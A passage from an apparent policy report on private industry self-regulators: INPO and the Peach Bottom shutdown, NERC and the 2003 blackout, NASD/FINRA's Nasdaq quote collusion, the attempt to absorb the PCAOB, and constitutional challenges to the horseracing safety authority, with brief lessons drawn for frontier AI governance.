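### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1989

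Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, would not listen to INPO. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a confidential letter to the company's board in January 1988. The letter is now public because Austin, one of the company's senior executives, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO's inspectors noticed in December 1984 that Peach Bottom's performance was declining, and told the chief executive that managers there were unwilling to confront poor work. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. The company's executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 he met the top two executives privately to raise an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The NRC also criticized management's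 defensive attitude in a report that June, and its chairman met the chief executive in November.

In October 1986 INPO inspected the plant again, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On March 24, 1987, the NRC received information that operators were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that the sleeping had gone on for at least five months, so it had probably begun by about the time INPO raised the rating.

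The NRC learned of the sleeping from six General Electric engineers, not from INPO, which had not discovered it. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after telling the company's managers had no effect. In interviews for the company's internal investigation, plant workers described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone in it was asleep.

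INPO had more influence once the plant was shut down. The company needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a board committee asked Pate for a briefing. In August 1987 he told the committee that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO inspected the plant again in September and returned its rating to 5. When the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, Pate insisted until it did. His January letter blamed the problems on senior management and criticized the company for holding only the plant's staff accountable. He asked the chief executive to share the letter with the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the NRC.

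According to StoneTurn, Rees describes in detail how INPO went about getting Peach Bottom's managers replaced. The NRC meanwhile proposed fining the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and 33 operators up to $1,000 each. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reports that the NRC had never before proposed fining individual operators. The plant did not get permission to restart until April 1989.

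INPO therefore understood what was wrong at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not make the company fix the problems. The insurer could not or did not do so either. It was entitled to a copy of every INPO evaluation from November 1984, so it presumably knew about the rating of 5, but Pate does not mention it taking any action. The NRC's warnings and private meetings had failed too. The NRC finally forced change by using its power to close the plant. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency had to prove only that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, not that an accident was likely.

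### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants improved after 1980. Ellis testified that in the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its full-power output and had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced more than 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to about one-sixth of its earlier level.

Rees thinks INPO was a powerful force behind this change. In his book, which is based on internal INPO documents and more than a hundred interviews, he describes the industry's safety practices before Three Mile Island as appalling. Utilities had run reactors much as they ran coal plants, with little appreciation of the greater risks. He also found that INPO's board, which consists of utility executives, rarely overruled its staff. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model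 for offshore drilling.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company that runs an American nuclear plant has always belonged to it, so there are no outsiders to compare with its members. The NRC became stricter over the same period, and The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements that opposed new plants. Owners also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gave the utilities most of the credit.

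The figures also come from INPO's own chief executive, and they mostly measure reliability. A plant can run reliably while a serious hazard builds up. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the NRC could have prevented the damage by following their own procedures. INPO, which had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years by then, also failed to prevent it.

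### Whether the public should see the ratings

People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not find out that the industry's own inspectors had put the plant in the lowest category. Critics, including some inside the industry, have objected to this secrecy for decades. In 1985 a group of executives under Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, reviewed INPO's work and recommended publicly naming the best and worst plants. According to StoneTurn, this was the group's only recommendation that the industry rejected. In 1992 the National Research Council also called for the nuclear industry to identify chronic poor performers, and said they should face the threat of losing their insurance.

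INPO replies that plant staff speak more freely when they know their words won't end up in a newspaper. At first it sent every report to all its members. After the Sillin review it gave each report only to the utility concerned, and Ellis said this made discussions of problems more candid. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, fought INPO over access to its reports for nine years, until the Supreme Court declined to take up the case in 1993.

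The need for candor is a reasonable argument for keeping interviews and detailed findings private, but a weaker one for hiding the ratings. The NRC and the insurer already see INPO's evaluations, and both can harm a plant more than bad publicity can. Public ratings would probably make some managers more guarded with inspectors, but would also give them a stronger reason to fix problems. StoneTurn suggests that utilities publish INPO's findings themselves, and says the owner of a low-rated plant in Washington state had recently done so.

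Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the industry to judge INPO. Rees got his INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that must answer public records requests because the federal government owns it.

### Voluntary rules for the grid

NERC faced a different problem, because power grids are interconnected and a failure in one state can black out another. Its central rule was that operators should always run the grid so that losing any single line or generator would not cause further failures. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one.

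After the 1965 blackout, Congress considered a bill to put a federal agency in charge of reliability. The industry formed NERC instead, and peer pressure worked very well for three decades, according to *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook* (Cook, 2001). Cook was NERC's general counsel, so he had reason to be generous about its past, but he also told the Senate that the voluntary system had stopped working.

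Cook mainly blamed competition. For most of NERC's history, each utility had its own territory and could pass the cost of running its system safely on to its customers. In the 1990s the industry opened its transmission lines to competing sellers of electricity, and companies that used to help each other became rivals. Following NERC's central rule could mean turning business away, because it required leaving spare capacity on the lines. Cook said some companies had found it cheaper to break the rules than to follow them. In the summer of 2000, some operators left equipment loaded above its known safe limits for long periods. Others took power from the grid that they had not arranged to buy, leaving their neighbors to cope with the consequences.

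NERC had anticipated this. After large blackouts in the western states in 1996, its board voted in January 1997 to require its regional councils to comply with its policies. Until then, the councils only had to make their "best efforts", according to Public Utilities Fortnightly. But NERC still could not punish anyone. A panel of outside experts and a federal task force both recommended turning it into a self-regulatory organization like those in the securities industry, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which mainly regulated energy markets.

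In February 1999 NERC's board approved a draft law that most of the industry supported. Several bills in Congress included it, but none passed. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes disputes over the role of the regional councils and over how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

### The blackout of August 2003

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. The blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. It began in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

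FirstEnergy's monitoring computers began failing shortly after 2 p.m. without its operators noticing. From 3:05 p.m. the company lost three major lines because it had not cut back the trees beneath them. The grid could have survived the loss of the first line. NERC's rule then gave the operators half an hour to prepare for another failure, but they did nothing because they did not know the line was down. About an hour after the first line failed, the collapse spread beyond Ohio.

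NERC's investigators found seven violations of its rules. FirstEnergy committed four, the regional coordinator that was supposed to oversee it committed two, and that coordinator shared responsibility for the last with a neighboring coordinator.

These violations don't fit Cook's explanation very well. FirstEnergy seems to have been badly prepared, and there is little sign that its operators chose to break the rules for profit that afternoon. The Task Force concluded that opening the industry to competition did not cause the blackout, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Relationship Between Competitive Power Markets and Grid Reliability*. Competition may still have made companies less willing to spend on tree trimming and training, but the investigators did not establish this.

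The Task Force also criticized NERC's standards. They included no specific requirement for cutting trees, and some were so vague that companies could interpret them as they liked. NERC's members voted on the standards, so the Task Force held the industry at least as responsible as NERC for their weakness. NERC's audits were irregular, and a company that failed one did not have to fix the problem. The Task Force thought clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting.

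FirstEnergy also owned Davis-Besse, the nuclear plant with the corroded lid, and the plant was still closed on the day of the blackout. Neither industry's private safety organization had corrected the company's failings in time.

### How NERC's rules became law

The blackout finally prompted Congress to act, although it took two years. President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on August 8, 2005. According to First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, the act included NERC's 1999 draft almost word for word.

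As with the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962, a bill had already been written when the disaster happened, but this time a private regulator, NERC, had prepared both the bill and the rules. In April 2005, four months before the Act, NERC replaced its old policies with 90 measurable standards, according to its timeline. Compliance was still voluntary. FERC certified NERC as the national reliability organization in 2006 and then reviewed 107 standards NERC had submitted. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them, and they became enforceable on June 18, according to Troutman's *The Brief History of Mandatory Reliability Standards*. The rules thus became binding less than two years after the Act, when NERC had been operating for 39 years.

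Very little passed to the government. NERC kept its staff and its role in writing standards, and its regional councils mostly turned into regional enforcement bodies covering much the same areas. FERC gained a new reliability office and the powers of a supervising agency. A standard has no legal force in the United States until FERC approves it. FERC also approves NERC's budget and procedures, hears appeals against its penalties, carries out its own investigations and can order NERC to deal with a particular problem. (This degree of control also matters for the constitutional test that recognized private bodies have to pass.)

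For 2025, FERC set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day. The rules apply to any company that uses, owns or operates part of the high-voltage grid. For years that meant 1,200 to 1,400 organizations, but the number recently rose above 1,800 as FERC pushed to register more wind and solar plants.

Legal force also brought paperwork, and First and Faugust joke that every violation once "demanded a novel". NERC and FERC gradually began to concentrate on the riskiest violations and handle minor ones more simply. First and Faugust work for the supervising agency, so they are inclined to approve of how the approach has evolved. Still, their account suggests that a private regulator can keep revising its methods after its rules become law, if its supervisor allows it.

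### Why INPO managed without legal force

INPO could work without legal authority of its own largely because the NRC had it. A utility that ignored INPO's advice risked more attention from the NRC, which could shut down its reactors. Before 2005, by contrast, FERC had no clear authority over grid reliability, so a company that ignored NERC had little to fear from the government.

INPO also had fewer companies to persuade. It had 26 members in 2010, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, where a low ranking could embarrass them. The North American grid, by contrast, had about 140 separate control centers balancing supply and demand in 2003, and many of the companies using it by then were newcomers with no history of cooperating with the others.

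Grid companies are also exposed to each other's failures, so shared exposure alone doesn't explain the difference. Richard Sergel, a former president of NERC, said the grid was only as strong as its weakest link. But reactor owners had seen one accident do lasting damage to their whole industry, while a blackout ends within days and customers keep buying electricity. INPO's advice also tended to pay for itself, because a plant with fewer breakdowns earns more. Following NERC's rules could cost a company sales, and most of the benefit went to its neighbors.

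Grid violations were also harder to notice. INPO's inspectors could see poor maintenance by walking around a plant, but a grid operator who overloaded a line usually went undetected because on most days nothing else failed. Plant inspections could still miss behavior such as sleeping on duty, which plant operators are unlikely to do in front of inspectors.

Two cases are too few to establish which of these differences mattered most. The evidence is probably strongest for the power to shut plants, because at Peach Bottom INPO had a small membership, a shared fear of accidents and a clear view of the plant's problems, and these were still not enough. Frontier AI developers are few, like the reactor owners, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on them all. But they compete far more directly than utilities did in 1979, and a developer that delays a model for safety testing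 may lose customers to one that doesn't.

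## US securities: a private regulator that was never absorbed

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to join it, pay its fees and obey its rules. It grew out of an industry committee formed in 1933. The committee's rules lost their legal force in 1935 and regained it under a 1938 law. That law put the dealers' organization under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, but kept it private. In 2025 Congress came close to absorbing a different private regulator, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

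### From an industry code to a federal law

In the 1930s, stocks outside the exchanges traded "over the counter", through a network of mostly small dealers. The dealers had belonged to a trade association since 1912, but it had no power to enforce its standards, and many members preferred it that way, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*.

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 offered securities dealers legal backing by letting each industry write a code of fair competition under government supervision, partly to stop the ruinous price-cutting of the Depression. The dealers' association drafted its code that year, and about 2,200 dealers approved the plan while 44 objected. By August 1934 the committee running the code had 2,754 members in 17 districts, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. The committee developed qualifying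 examinations for salesmen. Its regional officials also kept dealers from offering discounts that undercut the market, which protected the dealers more than their customers.

In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act, and the code lost its legal force. Administration officials asked the SEC to enforce it anyway, but the SEC preferred an independent body run by the industry. Joseph Kennedy, the SEC's chairman, assured dealers that a skeleton organization would carry on the good things the code had started. That autumn the code committee became the Investment Bankers Conference Committee, which worked closely with the SEC but had no legal powers.

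The SEC wanted the committee to explore how to organize the market, and planned to ask Congress for a law once the weaknesses were clear. The law was supposed to strengthen the committee, unlike the British fertility law, which replaced the voluntary body that came before it.

By October 1937 the two sides had agreed on conduct rules. They found it harder to agree on whether a firm could be both a broker, trading on a customer's behalf, and a dealer, selling the customer securities from its own holdings. The SEC saw an inherent conflict of interest and wanted firms to choose one role. It eventually settled for requiring them to tell customers which role they were playing.

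Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill in January 1938 that the SEC had largely drafted. The dealers bargained over it, asking, for instance, to change "violated" to "willfully violated". They had considerable leverage because the SEC knew so little about their market. In June an SEC official wrote that the agency had no detailed information on the market's trade practices and should get the industry's reactions before writing any rules. Leicht's worry about officials losing touch hardly applies here, since SEC officials started out ignorant of the market and could learn about it through the dealers' organization.

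The Maloney Act became law on June 25, 1938. Smaller firms feared that large eastern firms would dominate the new organization, and some considered forming regional ones. William O. Douglas, by then the SEC's chairman, advised the organizers to build "from the bottom up rather than the top down", and the SEC insisted on fresh elections. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC on August 7, 1939, and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year.

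The dealers' rules had gone about four years without legal force. No staff, records or money moved to the government. The 1933 committee had changed its name three times and become a private regulator with federal powers, which makes it a clear case of statutory recognition. Membership was voluntary at first, though members could deny outsiders the favorable prices they gave each other. Congress made it compulsory for most firms in 1983.

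The New York Stock Exchange regulated its own members until 2007, when the NASD merged with the exchange's regulation, enforcement and arbitration departments to form FINRA. Potter notes in *FINRA* that federal courts had upheld the arrangement as constitutional, but that it has since faced new challenges.

### How a rule or a disciplinary case moves through the system

Member firms pay for FINRA, mainly through fees. Its board includes industry governors, but the majority are public governors from outside the industry. FINRA examines firms, tests and registers individual brokers, and writes rules. Most of its rules can't take effect until the SEC approves them.

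An NASD rule can take years to come into force. In early 1991 the NASD formed a subcommittee to work on, among other things, a rule on short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The subcommittee's members were all market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a stock at the prices they quote. The NASD filed its proposal with the SEC on July 22, 1992. The SEC's release on the rule came almost two years later, on June 29, 1994, and put it in force only as an 18-month trial, according to the Federal Register (1994). The rule prohibited short sales at or below the best price buyers were offering if that price had just fallen. In 1996 the NASD had to ask for another extension, to November 4, according to the Federal Register (1996).

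The rule exempted qualified market makers, the kind of firm that had filled the subcommittee. These firms had a reasonable case for the exemption, since a market maker has to sell to customers even when it has run out of a stock. But the subcommittee should not have been made up only of firms that wanted the exemption.

The SEC can move much faster on rules it wants. On November 18, 1996, the NASD filed rule changes to carry out new SEC requirements on how dealers handle customers' orders, and the SEC (1997) partly approved them on January 10, less than two months later. Unlike the private bodies Ball has in mind, the NASD had coercive power, and how quickly it could change a rule depended a great deal on the SEC.

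Discipline starts inside FINRA, when examiners or other staff refer a suspected violation to the enforcement department, which can demand documents and testimony from the firm. If the department plans to bring charges, it normally sends the firm a Wells notice, a warning that lets the firm argue against them. The firm then settles, or FINRA files a complaint and the case goes to a hearing panel. Mondaq's *Report From FINRA Enforcement External Review* explains that panels usually stay close to the penalty ranges set by the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee. The firm can appeal to the Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

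### What two economists found in dealers' prices

The NASD opened the Nasdaq stock market in 1971 and both owned and regulated it. By the mid-1990s, Nasdaq was the second largest stock market in the country. Its market makers quoted a price at which they would buy each stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying and selling prices in the market, is a cost to investors. Someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would lose $250 to a spread of a quarter of a dollar, but only $125 to a spread of an eighth.

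Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, and if they were competing, they should have used all eight fractions. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz 1994) found that odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8, were almost completely missing from the quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the spread on those stocks could not fall below 25 cents. The other explanations tested, including how heavily a stock traded and the theory that traders use round prices to make bargaining easier, did not account for the pattern. That left the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

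Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) documented that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting at the investment bank Bear Stearns on May 24, an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads. Whatever the cause, dealers were able to cut spreads by nearly half overnight, so the earlier spreads had probably not reflected their costs.

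Godek (1996) disputed this reading in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributing the pattern to the way brokers sent orders to dealers. A broker often had a standing arrangement with one dealer, who filled the order at the market's best price even if another dealer had quoted it. A dealer who offered a better price would therefore attract few new orders. Godek argued that each stock's economic characteristics explained which fractions dealers used, with no need to assume collusion.

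The SEC opened its own investigation in the fall of 1994 and obtained evidence that no economist had. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of taped calls from traders' phone lines and took testimony from dealers. The SEC's 1996 report described an understanding that dealers whose own buying and selling prices for a stock were at least three-quarters of a dollar apart would quote it only in even eighths. Quotes for more than 80 percent of the main domestic Nasdaq stocks followed this rule before May 1994. Traders who broke it received angry phone calls, and some dealers refused to trade with them. One trader admitted that he had given in as a junior because he "wanted to be accepted."

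The SEC also found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private and anonymous trading system. This evidence against Godek is weakened by the fact that even a dealer acting alone had reason to behave differently there, since a better quote on Instinet didn't lower the price at which the dealer had to fill customers' orders on Nasdaq. The phone calls are more convincing, because dealers would have had little need to police a habit that suited each of them anyway. The Justice Department, which brought an antitrust case against Nasdaq dealers, found no evidence of an express agreement among all of them, but the SEC pointed out that an unspoken convention can also harm investors.

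### What the NASD had known

The NASD knew of the convention four years before the study. At a meeting of its Trading Committee in June 1990, one member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that anyone who narrowed a spread could expect phone calls. The committee decided to leave the matter to the Security Traders Association of New York, which had written in its newsletter the year before that breaking the convention was "clearly UNETHICAL".

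In June 1992 a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure in a memo to top management, and recommended protecting dealers who cut their prices. The NASD did not investigate. When Forbes reported the phone calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues he believed the report was true. After Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD denied them publicly and commissioned research to discredit them.

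The SEC attributed much of this to the influence of market makers. Committees made up largely of member firms' representatives decided whether NASD staff could bring a disciplinary case, then judged the case. They also voted on which firms could join. In New York, such a committee delayed applications from firms that planned to use an automatic small-order system that market makers disliked. The NASD was lax in enforcing rules that were inconvenient for market makers. From February to December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. In 1992 an NASD executive congratulated staff on a disciplinary case by praising their service to "our market maker customers".

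This is strong evidence of capture, and it happened under the kind of public supervision that is supposed to prevent it. The NASD had a second conflict of interest because it competed with the New York exchange for companies' listings. It worried about wide spreads mainly because they might drive companies away.

The SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD had already begun to reorganize on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman. It put regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. It also agreed to bring in professional hearing officers, give its staff more independence, and spend an extra $100 million over five years, mostly on market surveillance and enforcement staff. New SEC rules required dealers to show the public the better prices they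 had been quoting on private systems.

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found evidence that some anticompetitive practices continued after the new rules began to take effect in January 1997. Dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, presumably because nobody could retaliate against them.

The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market. It could censure the NASD and order changes, powers that Congress had strengthened in 1975. Until then, it could do little to a failing self-regulatory organization except write rules for it or cancel its registration, a threat too drastic to use often. But the SEC used its powers only after two outside economists raised the alarm. They could do so because dealers' quotes were available for study, unlike INPO's ratings of reactors.

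### Criticism from both sides

FINRA still faces accusations that it favors the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has made this charge repeatedly. Whistleblowers have said FINRA does little about problem brokers at the biggest firms. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, considers its fines too low and says some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply properly.

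A newer power lets FINRA label a high-risk brokerage "restricted" to warn investors, but FINRA did not use the label in the first year. SLCG, an economic consulting firm, used public records of complaints and regulatory actions to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers on either side of securities lawsuits and used its own judgment about which firms qualified, but zero is still surprisingly low.

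In 2026 FINRA acted on the opposite complaint, that it was too hard on firms. On June 30 it published a review of its enforcement by two outside experts, a law professor and a former SEC commissioner. The National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* says the 24 recommendations would address many of member firms' longstanding grievances. For instance, FINRA would consult firms before demanding documents and would not investigate some violations more than five years old. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, promised to draw on the recommendations to make enforcement "fair, transparent, and effective", but said it would take time.

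Mayer Brown, a law firm that represents financial companies, stresses in *FINRA Enforcement* (2026) that the review itself changed no rules. If FINRA follows the review, firms will be able to argue their side as soon as staff refer a case to enforcement, well before any charges.

The firms also say FINRA demands settlements far above its own guidelines. Mondaq reports that fines for medium and large firms sometimes exceed the recommended range by orders of magnitude. This does not contradict Bennett, because a fine can be many times the guideline and still cost a large brokerage less than a proper compliance department. Some of the recommendations are simply fair procedure, such as telling a firm what it is accused of. But a regulator that answers to both its members and the public should worry when its biggest recent enforcement reform responds mainly to its members.

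### The attempt to absorb the accounting board

Accounting firms also used to regulate themselves, reviewing each other's work under a program run by their professional association. That system lost its credibility after large frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, whose accounts auditors had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers and inspects the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards and punishes violations. It began by adopting the profession's existing standards as interim rules.

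The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation established by Congress, so it has always been closer to government than FINRA. The SEC appoints its members and approves its annual budget. Its money comes mainly from a fee on public companies and brokers, not from the accounting firms it inspects. This avoids most of the conflict of interest that Weil describes.

In April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a proposal to close the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and move its work to the SEC within a year. Republican leaders put the proposal into a large tax and spending bill, which passed the House 215 to 214 on May 22, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The SEC would have taken over the board's duties and powers, but the fee that pays for most of the work would have ended, according to Ho's *Former regulators, academics say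 provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd rule* (2025).

Dozens of former regulators and academics opposed the plan, and foreign audit regulators asked Congress to reconsider. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, said the claim that the transfer would reduce the federal deficit was a "contrivance". The board's chair, Erica Williams, argued that its work could not simply be "cut and pasted" into the SEC, according to Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill*.

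She had a point about staff. The SEC was shrinking, and it would have had to take on the work of an organization with a budget of about $400 million. About 18 percent of the SEC's employees left in the year to September 2025, according to Goodwin's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For 2025* (2026). The board's staff might also not have stayed for government salaries. The SEC's current chairman evidently thought the board's leaders earned too much, since he later praised their successors for accepting pay closer to "the ethos of public service".

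The proposal failed on procedure. The Senate was using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. The Byrd rule keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. On June 19 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, decided that closing the board was a change of policy, not of the budget, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*. The proposal would then have needed 60 votes, which it had no realistic chance of getting, and it was dropped from the bill.

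But the SEC could change the board without Congress. In January 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). A week later it appointed three new members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the accounting firm Ernst & Young. By June the board was proposing to drop some of the quality-control requirements it had adopted in 2024. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

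The SEC has also been building its own capacity to police auditors. In March it advertised for managers to lead a new group that would investigate violations of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggested that the SEC might be taking over as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC had not said so. The SEC's chief accountant had complained that firms drag out the board's cases because the law keeps them confidential until they end. Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* reports that in August the SEC set up a larger accounting unit whose work includes audit quality.

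If that interpretation is right, the SEC is absorbing part of the board's function without taking on its staff or needing a new law. But the board is not acting as if it expects to close. On November 10 it divided its enforcement division into five specialized units, and later that month approved a strategic plan that runs to 2030. Its $350 million budget for 2027 is a further cut and still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

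## US horseracing: legal limits on private regulators and on absorbing them

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation, writes and enforces the safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing in most of the United States. A 2020 federal law makes its rules binding. Since 2021, states, racetracks and horse owners have argued in court that Congress had no right to give a private body so much power. Their lawsuits are the best current guide to how far statutory recognition of a private regulator can go under the US Constitution. Other laws, mostly about money and federal employment, limit how the government can absorb a private body.

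### A private body that replaced state regulators

Until Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act in 2020, each state regulated racing through its own commission. The Act had support from both parties and followed several high-profile controversies and years of calls for common standards, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware weeks before the Act passed. Its racetrack safety rules took effect on July 1, 2022, and its anti-doping program on May 22, 2023. These rules had legal force from the start, whereas NERC tried out its grid rules for decades before they became binding.

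The Act moved power from public state commissions to a private national body, which is roughly the reverse of absorption. No power passed to the federal government.

The Authority's own nominating committee chooses its nine directors, five from outside the industry and four from inside it. Owners, trainers, jockeys and others who work with racehorses must register with the Authority and obey its rules. The Authority contracts with a unit of Drug Free Sport International, another private organization, to test horses for doping, investigate cases and bring charges. A trainer can be liable for a banned substance in a horse's sample without knowing how it got there.

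By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the latest appeals court opinion on the Act, describes one of them. Private investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that had become illegal two weeks earlier. The Authority accepted that he had bought it long before the ban and forgotten about it, but still fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which supervises the Authority, declined to review the case.

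### Carter Coal and what followed

The private nondelegation doctrine holds that a private body may not use government power without adequate public supervision. Its best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every other mine. The Supreme Court objected that the law gave power over a business to private persons whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of their competitors.

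Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the boards functioned "subordinately" to the commission, which set the prices. The Court has not struck down a federal law for delegating power to a private body since 1936, so the doctrine has mattered mainly in the lower courts and to the people who draft statutes.

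The Court returned to the issue in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, and a private corporation projects how much telecom companies will need to pay into it. The Court found this lawful because the FCC appointed the corporation's board and approved its budget, and the projections had no effect until the FCC accepted them. The corporation made no policy and was, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". A regulator that investigates and fines people does much more than make projections.

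### The dispute over rules, and how Congress settled it

The Authority proposes every rule, including the rules for its own investigations and hearings. The FTC publishes each proposal for comment and has 60 days to decide. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the Act and with rules it has already approved.

Under the original Act, the FTC could not reject a rule that was consistent with the Act just because it thought the policy was bad. When people objected to the Authority's rule on which horseshoes were allowed, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that this was unconstitutional because it made the private body superior to the agency. The court pointed out that the SEC, by contrast, can rewrite FINRA's rules.

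Congress fixed the problem before the end of the year with a short amendment in a large spending bill. The amendment copied almost word for word the language that governs the SEC's power over private securities regulators. The FTC can now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules to further any purpose of the Act, including when it disagrees with the Authority on policy. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have all accepted the amended arrangement. A private body can therefore draft all of an industry's rules as long as a public agency has final authority over them.

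The quick amendment is an exception to the slow lawmaking in most of these cases. Congress can repair an existing scheme in weeks if the change is small and can be attached to a bill that has to pass.

### Whether the FTC controls enforcement

The Authority can also demand documents, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and ask a court for an order to stop a violation. The FTC has less control over this enforcement. Anyone the Authority penalizes can ask an administrative law judge to consider the case afresh. The FTC can then review the judge's decision, also afresh, and take new evidence. The penalty applies in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

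The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Ohio, Tennessee and Michigan, upheld these powers in 2023, and the Eighth Circuit did the same in 2024. The Fifth Circuit struck them down in 2024, but the Supreme Court blocked that ruling in October while it considered the appeals. On June 30, 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court vacated all three decisions and told the appeals courts to reconsider. The two courts that have ruled since then reached the same conclusions as before.

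The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act for a second time on December 17, 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that the Authority's penalties are subject to review by the FTC, which can look at a case "with fresh eyes" and reverse the decision, according to Courthouse News' *Horse racing authority gets fresh OK from Sixth Circuit* (2025). The court had explained in 2023 that the FTC could also use its rulemaking power to control investigations, for instance by prohibiting onerous searches.

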